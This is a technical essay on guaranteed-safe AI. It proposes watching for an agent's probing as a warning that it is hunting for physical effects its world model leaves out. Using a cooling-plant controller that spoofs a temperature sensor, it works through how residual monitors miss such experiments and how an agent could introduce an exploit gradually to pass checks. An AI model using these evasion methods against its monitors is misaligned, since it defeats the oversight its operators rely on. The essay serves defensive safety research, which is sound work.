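# Watching for Information-Gathering by AI Agents as a Warning of Unmodeled Physical Exploits

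## What does a safety proof leave out, and why watch for probing?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee of safe behaviour. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue against relying on tests alone because testers can miss a serious failure, and because good test results carry over only if deployment resembles the tests. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of release. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m British public research programme, funds similar work.

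The guarantee, though, covers only a mathematical description of the world in which the agent acts. If the description omits some physical effect, the agent may be able to use that effect to cause harm even though the proof remains valid. One conceivable safeguard is to watch for experiments, because an agent that has to find such an effect before using it may be noticed while it is looking.

### The guarantee and its condition

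Besides the agent, a guaranteed-safe system has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of the agent's surroundings, detailed enough to answer what would follow from a given action. The *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* checks the agent against the specification, with the world model standing in for the world, and returns a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. (Machine-learning researchers often use "world model" for something else, the internal representation with which an AI system predicts its environment. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that those models serve prediction, and often leave operating assumptions and safety limits outside.)

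Dalrymple and colleagues write the agent's policy as π, a rule that turns the history of observations and actions into a probability for each possible next action. The world model m is a function that takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because the modeller may not know which distribution is right. The specification ψ gives each pair (π, m) a score between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates this score, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. Because the score depends only on π and m, it stays the same even if the real physics differs from the physics in m. The guarantee therefore holds only relative to the model.

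Proofs about ordinary software already depend on conditions like these. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that keeps other programs apart), have a machine-checked proof that its code is correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions. The hardware must behave as the formal model predicts, free from tampering and within its operating limits. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or must not misbehave. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, and the developers acknowledge that the model omits some relevant ones, such as timing. The proof can therefore be correct and still leave room for attack. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken some verified systems through the physics of the hardware, citing work on RowHammer, in which rapid access to one row of memory cells flips bits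 in a neighbouring row.

The same condition applies in robotics, where engineers use control barrier functions to keep a machine inside a safe region. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) cautions that this guarantee is no better than the estimate of the machine's state and the modelling assumptions behind it.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of predicting too many outcomes. They do not ask for a complete model, which nobody could compute with. A *coarse model* represents large-scale quantities such as temperatures, positions or stored bits and leaves out the finer physics beneath them. It can meet their standard if it is a *sound abstraction*, meaning that its predicted outcomes always include whatever the finer physics can produce. There would then be little reason to worry about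 an agent looking for omitted physics, because nothing it found could lead to an outcome the verifier had not considered. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes sound abstractions of physical laws as still challenging to construct. Making proofs easier to produce does not fix a model that omits a relevant effect, and Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, the current thesis of the ARIA programme, expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions as proof search scales up.

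Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple bound on how safe a policy is when the model is imperfect. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step lasts 30 seconds, the bound is 99.7% after a day, or 2,880 steps, and about 35% after a year. These are lower bounds, so the actual probability could be higher. The larger difficulty is estimating ε. Engineers would presumably use data from ordinary operation, where the system runs into the model's errors by chance. An agent that seeks out situations where the model is wrong will have a different ε, and routine data may be of little use in estimating it.

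### A cooling plant

A cooling plant can illustrate these terms, and real plants come close to the example. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a learned controller that managed the air on the server floor of a large data centre. It set a fan speed and a water-valve opening for each of many dozens of air-handling units, and predicted temperatures and air pressures along the server rows in 30-second steps. The controller worked even though its model was coarse and linear and the true dynamics are not linear. Learned controllers were later used elsewhere. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two live sites, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a production deployment that saved 14–21%.

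Suppose engineers equip such a controller with a safety proof, which none of these studies did. Their world model tracks temperatures, flows and fan speeds. The specification requires every server aisle to stay below a temperature limit, and the verifier proves that every aisle does so in the model. The model omits vibration, though fans shake the structures around them. It also omits electromagnetic coupling, though the drives that power the fan motors switch large currents, which can induce small voltages in nearby sensor cables.

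Each of these is an *unmodeled effect*, a real physical influence missing from the world model. Vibration is a realistic example. According to the US Department of Energy's sourcebook *Improving Fan System Performance*, many fans have resonant frequencies at speeds below their normal operating speed, and running them at those speeds can cause damaging vibration. High vibration eventually cracks welds and loosens fittings. The sourcebook's remedy is to program the drive to avoid those speeds, but nothing in a model that includes only speed and airflow would lead a controller to avoid them.

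The controller might slow a fan to save power and accidentally settle at a resonant speed. The vibration could then loosen joints, so that air leaks and an aisle overheats. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) call this kind of accident a negative side effect in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. They consider it inevitable that any agent's model is incomplete. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. The vacuum cleaner was not trying to find anything out, so an alarm for experiments would have had nothing to detect.

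An *exploit* is the use of an unmodeled effect to reach an outcome that the designers meant the proof to exclude. Suppose the controller earns reward for using little power while the temperature readings stay under the limit, and it discovers that a certain pattern of switching in a fan drive lowers a nearby sensor's reading by two degrees. It can then save power by letting the aisle run above the limit while every reading stays below it. The controller could do this without malice, given only an ordinary reward and a way to find the pattern.

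An agent may need to take *information-gathering actions*, or *probing* for short, to find an unmodeled exploit. These are actions that are useful to the agent at least partly because of what they reveal. Most probing is innocent. The controller that Lazic and colleagues built began with a few hours of it, moving the fans and valves at random within a safe range to learn how the plant responded. They compared three hours of this data with a week of records from the old controllers. The week of records held 56 times as much data but was less informative, because the old controllers had kept conditions so steady, and the controller trained on it cost about 7% more in power and water. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention another example of probing, in which a car alarmed its driver by swerving left and right several times to locate itself in its lane.

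Decision theorists measure the benefit of such actions by the *value of information*, which is the expected gain from deciding after an observation instead of before it. In a made-up example, routine control is worth 10 to the agent, and trying the sensor trick is worth 100 if the coupling is real and −20 if it is not. If the agent gives the coupling a 5% chance, trying the trick blind is worth 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 20 = −14, so without a test it sticks to routine and gets 10. If it can run a decisive test first, it uses the trick when the test succeeds and returns to routine when the test fails, which is worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5. The test is therefore worth 4.5, and the agent should be willing to sacrifice up to that much performance to run it. The test would be worth only 1.5 if the agent were 95% confident in the coupling, and nothing if it were certain.

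### The argument for a probing flag

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring a running system for signs that its world model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy backup system ready to take over. A *residual monitor*, which compares the model's predictions with the sensor readings, can detect an unmodeled effect only after it disturbs those readings. A *probing flag* would respond to information-gathering that neither the assigned task nor the world model explains. In the cooling plant, it might go off when the controller steps one fan drive through a series of switching patterns on a mild night, with no change in server load to explain it. Ideally, the alarm would come while the controller was still searching, so that a simpler, more trusted *backup controller* could take over before any harm occurred.

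Their paper does not propose this alarm. The case for it is an inference from their framework, and it needs four premises:

1. The agent does not already know how to use the unmodeled effect.
2. It can learn how only by acting.
3. Those actions leave a trace in what the monitor sees.
4. The monitor can tell that trace apart from ordinary work.

The safeguard fails if any one of its four premises is false. If each premise held with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, all four would hold together about 66% of the time. Their independence is doubtful, and nobody has measured the actual probabilities. But we can predict how each failure would look to the people who investigate afterwards, and the four would look quite different.

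An agent that already knew an exploit would have no need to test it. It could have learned the exploit in training, since the warning about resonant fan speeds, for example, is in a public manual. The first odd switching pattern in the log would then be the exploit itself, and even a very sensitive probing flag would have no earlier experiment to detect.

The log could look just as clean if the agent started out ignorant but learned without experimenting. The controller receives sensor data all day, and the fans respond to changing server loads in normal operation. If the coupling shows up in those routine records, the agent might find it by analyzing them. It might also work the coupling out from general physics. Investigators would have to examine what the agent received and computed, because its actions would not show how it learned. They might find the pattern in weeks of ordinary readings.

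The controller may also experiment without the monitor detecting it. Suppose the monitor records each fan's speed once every 30 seconds. It would miss a burst of switching that begins and ends between two records, as well as any change in switching pattern that keeps the speed constant. A radio receiver installed beside the drive might have picked up hundreds of these trials. The sign of this failure is a disagreement between the monitor's record and another instrument's. Of the four cases, this is the only one where a better sensor is the obvious repair.

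Every trial may also be in the log and look like tuning. The controller in the data centre kept updating its model after the exploration phase, and Lazic and colleagues remark that a long-running system might need further exploration to cope with rare conditions or drift. Such a controller has many legitimate reasons to vary a fan. An analyst who knows the outcome can go back and mark the experiments, but the monitor had to classify them without that knowledge. It either let them pass or raised the same alarm over so much legitimate tuning that the operators stopped responding. Which happens depends largely on where the engineers set the threshold.

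## What do guaranteed-safe AI proposals already do about unmodeled physics?

A probing flag would be worth building only if it caught something other safeguards miss. Guaranteed-safe AI proposals already include several ways to handle an incomplete model. Designers can add more physics to the model, deliberately broaden its predictions, or leave a margin for error. They can also keep the system in conditions where the physics is well understood, and compare the model with sensor readings while the system runs. All of these help, but most work much better against effects that somebody has already thought of.

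### Putting more physics into the model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on six levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit model. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At Level 2, a machine-learned system produces causal models, and the designers test whether it assigns enough probability to models that scientists have written. At Level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full. A Level 4 model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws. Level 5 uses no world model, because the verifier proves that the specification holds in every possible world. One system can mix levels, for example by using Level 5 for its sensors and a lower level for the people around it.

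For unmodeled effects, the important step is from Level 3 to Level 4. An expert who audits a model of the cooling plant will check the equations for airflow and heat, but may never consider the wiring. A Level 4 proof would have to account for the wiring, because it has to cover every physical state of the plant, including those in which a fan drive induces a voltage in a sensor cable.

The condition for a sound abstraction is short. Let x be the complete physical state, and let f be the physics, which turns x into the next state f(x). Let c(x) be the coarse description of x, such as a list of temperature readings. The coarse model G takes a description and returns the set of descriptions that it allows next. If the physics is deterministic, and we leave the agent's actions aside for a moment, the model is sound when

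c(f(x)) ∈ G(c(x)) for every physical state x.

On the left, we let the physics run and then describe the result, while on the right, we describe the state first and then use the model to predict. The right side must allow whatever the left side produces. Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general version, in which the dynamics can be random and one physical state can have several descriptions.

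Suppose a sensor in a server aisle reads 24°C, and the model allows the next reading to be anything from 23.5 to 24.5°C. If some switching pattern in a fan drive would pull the reading down to 22°C, the model is unsound, even if it has matched every recorded reading. The soundness condition covers all physical states, not just those that have occurred.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect meeting this standard to take an immense amount of computation. They suggest building the model in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. They also acknowledge that a perfect model of the dynamics would not be enough. For instance, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. Similarly, in the cooling plant, the laws of electromagnetism describe how a switching current induces a voltage in a nearby cable, but not where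 an electrician ran the cable.

Some critics doubt that a complicated world can be modeled accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate models should be too. This reply is weaker for exploits than for elaborate plans, because an agent using the sensor trick needs to model only one cable and one drive accurately, while the verifier's model has to cover every effect the agent might use.

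To address physics that nobody understands yet, the paper separately proposes that the specification require the system to stay within domains where physicists know their theories to be accurate. It cites the physicist Sean Carroll for the view that current theory is already complete in such domains, and gives quantum gravity as an example of a topic that appears irrelevant to present AI systems.

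Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's core authors, has defended this view in an online debate with critics of formal verification. Following Carroll, he argued that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience. His exceptions were black holes, neutron stars, the early universe and energies above about 10¹¹ electron volts. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electron volts, which is far below that limit.

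One critic offered to bet against Omohundro, arguing that nobody can calculate what the Standard Model predicts for turbulence or most manufacturing processes, so a conflict between theory and everyday observation could go unnoticed. The critic also pointed out that high-energy cosmic rays reach us every day. Omohundro replied that most of them carry only 10⁶ to 10⁹ electron volts, and that an adversary would find the rare extreme ones very hard to produce. The Large Hadron Collider needs 27 kilometres of superconducting magnets to reach about 10¹³ electron volts.

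A third participant agreed with Omohundro about the physics but probably not about verification. This participant held that a computer of unlimited power could derive the freezing point of water from the Standard Model, and that the answer would match experiment. But engineers have no such computer, the participant said, so they use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, fill the gaps with measurements, and overbuild their systems to damp effects they cannot model.

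Omohundro is probably right about fundamental physics, but that does little to protect the cooling plant. An agent could exploit fan vibration, induced voltages or RowHammer, all of which involve known physics at everyday energies. The gap is more likely to be between the physics we know and the coarse model we have enough computing power to run.

Engineers could write a similar requirement for the coarse model that keeps the plant within tested fan speeds and server loads. But they would have to define those limits with variables they already track, so a strange switching pattern at an ordinary fan speed would count as normal operation.

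### RowHammer as a worked case

Software verification gives a good example of what adding a physical effect to a model involves. Proofs about programs normally assume that writing to one memory location leaves the others alone, and RowHammer breaks this assumption. A memory chip stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip typically rewrites every row at least once every 64 milliseconds. Each access to a row slightly speeds up the leakage in neighbouring rows. A program that accesses one row hundreds of thousands of times between rewrites can drain a capacitor in a neighbouring row enough to flip its bit.

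Omohundro has suggested that a full solution would probably need a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics. Berger and Naseredini, in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer*, make surprising progress without one. They leave the programming language as it is and change only what a memory access does. An access normally turns one memory state into another, but in their semantics it produces a probability distribution over memory states, because it may also flip bits nearby. Each location has a victim set of locations that an access to it might corrupt. The access can change those locations in any way, with any probability up to certainty, but it can't corrupt any location outside the set.

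Berger and Naseredini use this model to prove that keeping data far apart in physical memory, a well-known defence, works. The proof requires that no location the program uses lies in the victim set of any other location it uses, and that the program touches nothing outside this protected group. After any number of steps, the program then has the same instructions left to run, the same values in its protected memory and the same record of accesses as it would on a perfect chip. The proof is by induction. An access can corrupt only its own victim set, which the program never reads, so the next step is unaffected. They wrote the whole proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

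The resulting coarse model leaves out semiconductor physics but still covers its consequences by exaggerating them. But the model depends on facts about the chip that no proof can supply. Engineers have to measure how far the disturbance reaches on each device, which is hard because chips rearrange addresses internally and manufacturers do not publish the row layout. The reach can also be longer than people thought, as with the Half-Double attack, which flips bits beyond the immediately neighbouring rows.

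The model also assumes that a fault depends only on the current access and the current contents of memory, not on what happened earlier. This excludes the gradual loss of charge that causes RowHammer, so a real chip is not strictly an instance of the model. Berger and Naseredini acknowledge this and expect their proof to extend to a model that includes history. That seems plausible, because the proof relies on where corruption can occur and hardly at all on when.

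Other researchers have made different compromises. *Verifying Programs Under Custom Application-Specific Execution Models* (2018) assumes that any write to an unreliable region of memory may go wrong, and checks a graph algorithm under that assumption. *ALARM* (2022) represents the memory as a state machine and treats a bit flip as certain once the number of accesses passes a threshold. It can also count accesses in large steps, which makes the model more manageable but less expressive. *HammerSim* (2026) aims for realism by using flip probabilities derived from measured chips in a simulator of a complete computer. Such a simulation can show what happens under particular workloads, but it does not give a guarantee for all of them.

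All of these models came after researchers demonstrated the effect in 2014. Someone verifying a program in 2010 would have had no reason to define a victim set. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious plan, in which sensors, memory devices and processors would each come with a physics-based proof and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. That would close many of the gaps that attackers use today. But unless the component models were sound abstractions, each proof would still cover only the effects that the modeller had thought to include.

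### Predicting too much, and allowing for error

Designers can also protect against an effect they haven't identified by having the model return a wider set of possible outcomes and requiring the verifier to prove that every one is safe. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend it for modelling people, since a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both understandable and accurate.

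The same method would work on the temperature sensors. Suppose the true limit for an aisle is 27°C, and the model allows any reading to be wrong by up to 2.5 degrees. The controller can then pass verification only if it keeps the readings at or below 24.5°C. If it discovers a switching pattern that lowers a reading by two degrees, the aisle still stays within the limit, even if nobody knew about the cable.

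This may be the most useful existing remedy, but it requires colder aisles, which use more power, and every extra margin adds to that use. If the model allowed all the fans to fail at once, the verifier would reject every controller. The designers also have to choose the margin without knowing which effects it must cover. A coupling that lowered the reading by three degrees would defeat a margin of 2.5 degrees, and a margin on the sensors would not protect against vibration that loosens a duct.

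Designers who cannot rule out errors in the model can at least quantify them. The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound from the previous section falls quickly as n grows unless ε is tiny. If ε is 0.0001 and n is 10,000, the bound is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 30 seconds a step, 10,000 steps take about three and a half days.

The formula holds only if ε limits the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right up to then. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the errors could be spread so that every run contains one. The best possible guarantee is then 1 − nε, which is zero in this example.

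An agent that looks for errors in the model lowers the bound even further. If it spends 100 of the 10,000 steps in conditions where the model is wrong 5% of the time, the bound falls from 37% to about 0.2%, even though the agent behaves normally for the other 99% of the run.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how long the system may run before it needs fresh verification, and shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode if verification fails. Over 1,000 steps, the bound would be about 90%. But verifying the same controller against the same model would repeat the original proof. Restarting the count is justified only if something has tested the model in the meantime.

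### Checking the model while the system runs

A residual monitor provides such a test. At each step, it predicts the next readings from the current readings, the controller's action and the world model. If the actual readings differ from the prediction by more than some tolerance, the backup controller takes over.

The backup is needed because switching off a controller can be dangerous, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out for a moving car. In their self-driving example, the backup has to satisfy a smaller core specification, and its world model makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings, so its guarantee should hold in more situations. But the two controllers can still miss the same problem. If the backup in the cooling plant relied on the same misleading sensor, it would let the aisle overheat too.

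ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has included monitors and backups from the start. The programme's 2024 thesis, which Dalrymple wrote as its director, centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of another agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. Researchers would also train a backup policy that gave up some performance for stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. The system would switch to this policy whenever verification of the main policy failed. The thesis also proposed monitoring the sensor inputs and state estimates used in the safety certificate, to detect when the real environment departed from the model. These are sensible quantities to monitor, but they are ones the designers already knew were important.

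The programme changed direction in its revised thesis of May 2026. Ammann explains that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18m from fine-tuning machine-learning models to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. It kept run-time monitoring as an extra layer of defence. The new thesis also describes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup controller as a single system. This is better than certifying them separately, because a handover can go wrong even if both controllers are safe on their own. For example, the backup might take over when an aisle is already too hot for it to bring back to a safe temperature.

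The most carefully worked-out monitor of this type predates both theses. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from the observation that any model of a physical system will deviate from the real one. Its method transfers a safety proof from the model to the actual machine, one step at a time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains the method clearly.

The engineers first write a model that combines the controller's decisions with the equations of motion. They prove that every state the model can reach from any acceptable starting state is safe. ModelPlex then turns the question "could the model have led from this state to that one?" into an arithmetical formula with blanks for the measured values. The monitor fills in the blanks while the car is driving. If the formula is true, the safety proof covers the new state. If a car that should have slowed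 from 20 to 19.5 metres per second is still doing 19.9, the formula is false and the proof no longer applies.

Simplex monitors, an earlier kind of run-time monitor, guard against bad decisions by an untrusted controller. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex monitors do this and also check that the physical surroundings comply with the model. Engineers generate ModelPlex monitors from the verified model, with a proof that the monitors are correct. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proof to the controller's executable code and tried the result on commodity robot hardware. Safety then depended on whether the physical environment behaved as the model required, which the monitors checked during operation.

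This gives residual monitors a strong guarantee. Suppose every run that fits the model is safe, and the monitor checks every step using accurate measurements. Then any exploit that makes a real run unsafe must cause at least one check to fail, no later than the moment of the violation.

The alarm may come too late, and the measurements may be wrong. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes that a monitor detects a departure from the model through its physical effects, and that recovery depends on the fallback taking over as soon as the departure begins. An overheating aisle might allow enough time for that, but a sudden mechanical failure might not. The sensor trick is worse because it corrupts the numbers that go into the formula. The monitor could then confirm that the reading is below 27°C while the aisle is hotter than that.

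Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, tested residual monitoring on simulated and real robots, without a safety proof. Their world model was a neural network trained together with the controller. At every step, it predicted the next 16 observations. Once those steps had passed, the researchers averaged the differences between prediction and observation.

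The method detected some large disturbances. A simulated walking figure had an average error of 2 or less until the researchers increased gravity by 50%. It then fell repeatedly, and the error rose with each fall. They also hit a 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick, which produced a clear peak in the error. In a simulated version of that flight, a sudden push raised the error from below 0.25 to above 0.5.

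A simulated robot arm gave a less reassuring result. While the arm held a ball in place, the error was about 0.4. The researchers then tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint to imitate a fault, and the error rose to about 1.0. But it had already reached about 1.5 earlier in the same run, while the arm was picking up the ball normally. Any fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have raised false alarms during normal operation. The error in predicting the reward did increase sharply after the fault, so a monitor that used both errors might have done better.

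Domberg and Schildbach also report that they could not distinguish some changes from noise in the overall error, though individual variables often moved noticeably. They recommend monitoring variables separately or in small groups. In all of these experiments, the researchers imposed the disturbance from outside. No controller was searching for an unmodeled effect or had an incentive to keep the prediction error small.

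### Why a residual monitor stays silent during a search

We can now say exactly when a residual monitor will miss an experiment. As before, x is the complete physical state and c(x) its coarse description. Let x′ be the state after the next step, and a the full command that the controller sends. The world model represents only a coarse version of the command, b(a), such as the average fan speed. The monitor raises an alarm if

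c(x′) ∉ G(c(x), b(a)).

Suppose that on one night at the plant, the controller drives a fan with its usual switching pattern. On another night, it tries twelve unusual patterns, all with the same average speed. These induce small voltages in a cable but do not yet change any temperature reading. The physical states and the commands differ between the two nights, but c(x), c(x′) and b(a) are the same at every step, so the monitor makes the same comparisons. If it raised no alarm on the first night, it cannot raise one on the second until a modeled variable changes, and then only if the change falls outside the range that G allows.

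The controller could learn something from such a night without setting off an alarm. Some result of the experiment has to reach the controller, but it could arrive through an input that the model leaves out, such as a current reading from the drive itself, or through the temperature sensor, hidden in the noise. Suppose the temperature readings normally scatter by about 0.1 degrees, the monitor tolerates a deviation of 0.5, and one of the patterns shifts the reading by 0.05. A single reading will almost never trigger the alarm. But if the scatter is independent from one reading to the next, the controller can average 100 readings and estimate the shift to within about 0.01 degrees, which is enough to be confident that the shift is real.

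A monitor could average its readings too, but it would have to group them by the switching pattern the drive was using at the time. The controller's commands contain this information, but the temperature record does not.

Once the controller starts to use the effect, a residual monitor has a better chance of catching it. An abrupt drop of two degrees would be well outside the tolerance. But a controller that introduced the pattern gradually, lowering the reading by 0.1 degrees at each step, would pass every one-step check and reach the full two degrees in ten minutes. A monitor that looked 16 steps ahead, as Domberg and Schildbach's does, would record an average error of 0.85 degrees and could raise the alarm before then. However, 16-step predictions are less accurate than one-step predictions, so the engineers might have to tolerate larger errors.

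The plant can log the controller's commands on both nights, and the logs show one switching pattern on the first night and twelve on the second. The residual monitor doesn't use this difference because the world model treats all the patterns as the same action, but a probing flag would. If the log kept the commands in enough detail, the flag could go off while every temperature was still normal, without relying on a sensor that the controller had learned to manipulate.

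If the designers broaden G's predictions to cover sensor errors of 2.5 degrees, they also widen the range of readings that the residual monitor accepts. This does no harm if the true effect is within that margin, because the proof already allows for it. If the true effect is larger, the monitor will react more slowly than it would with a tighter model.

### Forbidding the incentive to learn

No published design appears to use probing itself as the alarm. Omohundro came close to asking for such a design in the debate about physics. He expected that a hostile AI would look for flaws in our model of the universe, and hoped that our infrastructure could detect attempts to push it outside the conditions in which the model is valid. That alarm would go off only if the agent tried to push the system outside those conditions, so an agent could experiment with switching patterns at normal temperatures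 and speeds without triggering it.

The closest idea in the guaranteed-safe literature is a specification requiring that the AI have no incentive to find out any information about the external world. Dalrymple and colleagues give this as an example of a "conservative" specification, one that is stricter than safety requires but may be easier to state. An agent that met it would have no reason to probe, so there would be no need to watch for probing. They mention the idea only briefly, citing earlier work, and warn that conservative specifications bring difficulties of their own.

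The requirement would be too strict for most useful agents. A cooling controller, for example, has to learn how the plant responds. Designers could relax the rule so that the controller may learn about server loads and airflow but nothing else. They would then need a list of what it may not learn, and the induced voltage would be missing from that list for the same reason it is missing from the model. They could instead give the agent fewer inputs to learn from, but this would also restrict what it could do.

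A more basic difficulty is that the verifier may calculate the agent's incentive from the designers' world model rather than from the agent's beliefs. In the example from the previous section, a test of the sensor trick was worth 4.5 to an agent that gave the coupling a 5% chance of being real. The designers' world model contains no coupling, so it effectively gives that chance as zero. A verifier using that model would calculate that the test was worth zero and certify that the agent had no incentive to run it, even though the agent would still value it at 4.5. Unless the verifier had access to the agent's beliefs, the first evidence of this disagreement could be the agent's decision to run the test.

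## Must an agent experiment before it can exploit physics nobody modeled?

That decision is a useful warning only if the agent has to make it. Under the first two premises it does, because the agent starts out ignorant of the effect and can learn about it only by acting. Control theorists and statisticians have worked out the minimum variation and data needed to discover an unknown effect, but the data does not have to come from experiments that the agent chose.

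### Why a constant input reveals so little

Engineers often build a model of a machine from records of its inputs and outputs, a practice known as system identification. Suppose they describe a temperature sensor in the cooling plant by

reading = T + c + b·s.

Here T is the true air temperature and c is the sensor's constant error. The input s is 1 while a nearby fan drive uses a certain switching pattern and 0 otherwise, and b is the unknown amount by which the pattern changes the reading. If the drive never uses the pattern, b does not affect the readings, so no amount of data will reveal it. If the drive always uses the pattern, the readings depend only on the sum c + b, so a pattern that lowers the reading by two degrees looks the same as a sensor that always reads two degrees low. To distinguish b from c, something has to switch s between 0 and 1.

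*Persistent excitation* generalizes this requirement. Overlapping windows of K consecutive input values form the columns of a matrix, and the input is persistently exciting of order K if no row of this matrix is a weighted sum of the others. A constant input has only order 1, because the two rows are identical when K = 2.

*A note on input signal generators* (2026) summarizes how much excitation is needed to learn everything a linear system can do over L steps, if the system has n internal state variables and no noise. An input with excitation of order L + n always gives enough data, whatever state the system starts in. An input of order less than L never does, and for orders in between, the answer can depend on the starting state. If n is 4 and L is 5, order 9 is enough. Reaching that order takes a record of at least 17 steps, or eight and a half minutes at 30 seconds a step.

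According to *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* (2025), for any input that does not meet this condition, one can construct a system that the input would fail to reveal. But such an input may still reveal the particular system that the engineers, or the agent, have.

It also makes no mathematical difference whether the controller varied the fan to learn something, a technician varied it after a repair, or a heatwave forced the change. In *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023), the test for whether a record identifies the true system depends only on the recorded numbers. The old controllers that Lazic and colleagues replaced had kept conditions so steady that a week of their records was poor data to learn from, but another plant's records might be much more informative.

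### How many experiments does causal discovery need?

Variation alone can still mislead. Fans speed up when servers are busy, so a record may show high fan speeds alongside high temperatures even though the fans are cooling the aisle. Setting the fan speed at random removes this confusion because the speed no longer depends on how busy the servers are.

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) counts how many such experiments it takes to find every causal link among N variables. For two variables, A and B, randomizing A alone shows whether A affects B, but if it doesn't, B might still affect A. Observing both without interfering shows whether a direct link exists, though often not which way it runs. Each pair therefore needs either one experiment that randomizes just one of the two and one that only observes both, or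 two experiments that randomize A and B in turn.

To find the causal links among N variables, an experimenter who can randomize only one variable at a time needs N − 1 experiments in the worst case. One who can randomize many at once needs only about log₂(N) + 1. This experimenter numbers the variables in binary and, in experiment i, randomizes those whose i-th digit is 1. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomizes exactly one of them. A final round of plain observation shows which pairs are linked. For 64 variables, this takes seven experiments instead of 63, or 19 if each experiment can randomize at most eight variables.

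Eberhardt and colleagues assume no hidden common causes, no feedback, no prior knowledge on the experimenter's part, and unlimited data from each experiment. None of these assumptions holds in a cooling plant. Hidden causes and feedback make discovery harder, and prior knowledge makes it easier.

An agent looking for an exploit also doesn't need to map every link. It only needs to find one drive that affects one sensor. It could test all 64 drives in a single experiment by varying them independently at random and checking which ones the sensor's reading follows. Sometimes an agent can work out the direction of links from existing records, without intervening at all. If two quantities vary independently in the records but are correlated among cases where a third quantity is the same, then under the same assumptions the third is an effect of both.

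### How many trials does a noisy effect need?

One experiment may take many trials, because sensor noise can hide a small effect. Statisticians can put a lower limit on the number.

Suppose the agent is deciding whether the switching pattern shifts the reading by a certain amount or has no effect. Each reading is somewhat more likely under one of these hypotheses than under the other. The *evidence per trial*, D, is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of a reading's likelihood under the true hypothesis to its likelihood under the false one. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is measured in nats.

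The agent wants to be wrong with probability at most δ under either hypothesis. It must therefore conclude "the effect is real" with probability at least 1 − δ if that is true, and at most δ if it is false. These two probabilities are themselves (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ) nats apart. No way of processing the readings can separate the hypotheses further than the readings themselves do, so the expected number of trials N must satisfy

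E[N] ≥ (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ) / D.

*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) proves a more general inequality for an agent that chooses among several noisy options and decides as it goes when to stop. The bound above is the case with a single option.

For δ = 0.01, the numerator is 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5 nats. If the noise is Gaussian and the effect is d standard deviations, each trial gives d²/2 nats of evidence. An effect of 1 standard deviation therefore gives 0.5 nats per trial and requires about 9 trials, while an effect a tenth that size gives 0.005 nats per trial and requires about 900, a hundred times as many.

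The temperature readings in the cooling example scatter by about 0.1 degrees, and the controller acts every 30 seconds, which gives these minimums:

| Shift in the reading | Evidence per trial (nats) | Expected trials, at least | Time at 30 seconds a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001°C | 0.00005 | 90,000 | 31 days |
| 0.01°C | 0.005 | 900 | 7.5 hours |
| 0.05°C | 0.125 | 36 | 18 minutes |
| 0.1°C | 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 minutes |
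| 2°C | 200 | 1 | 30 seconds |

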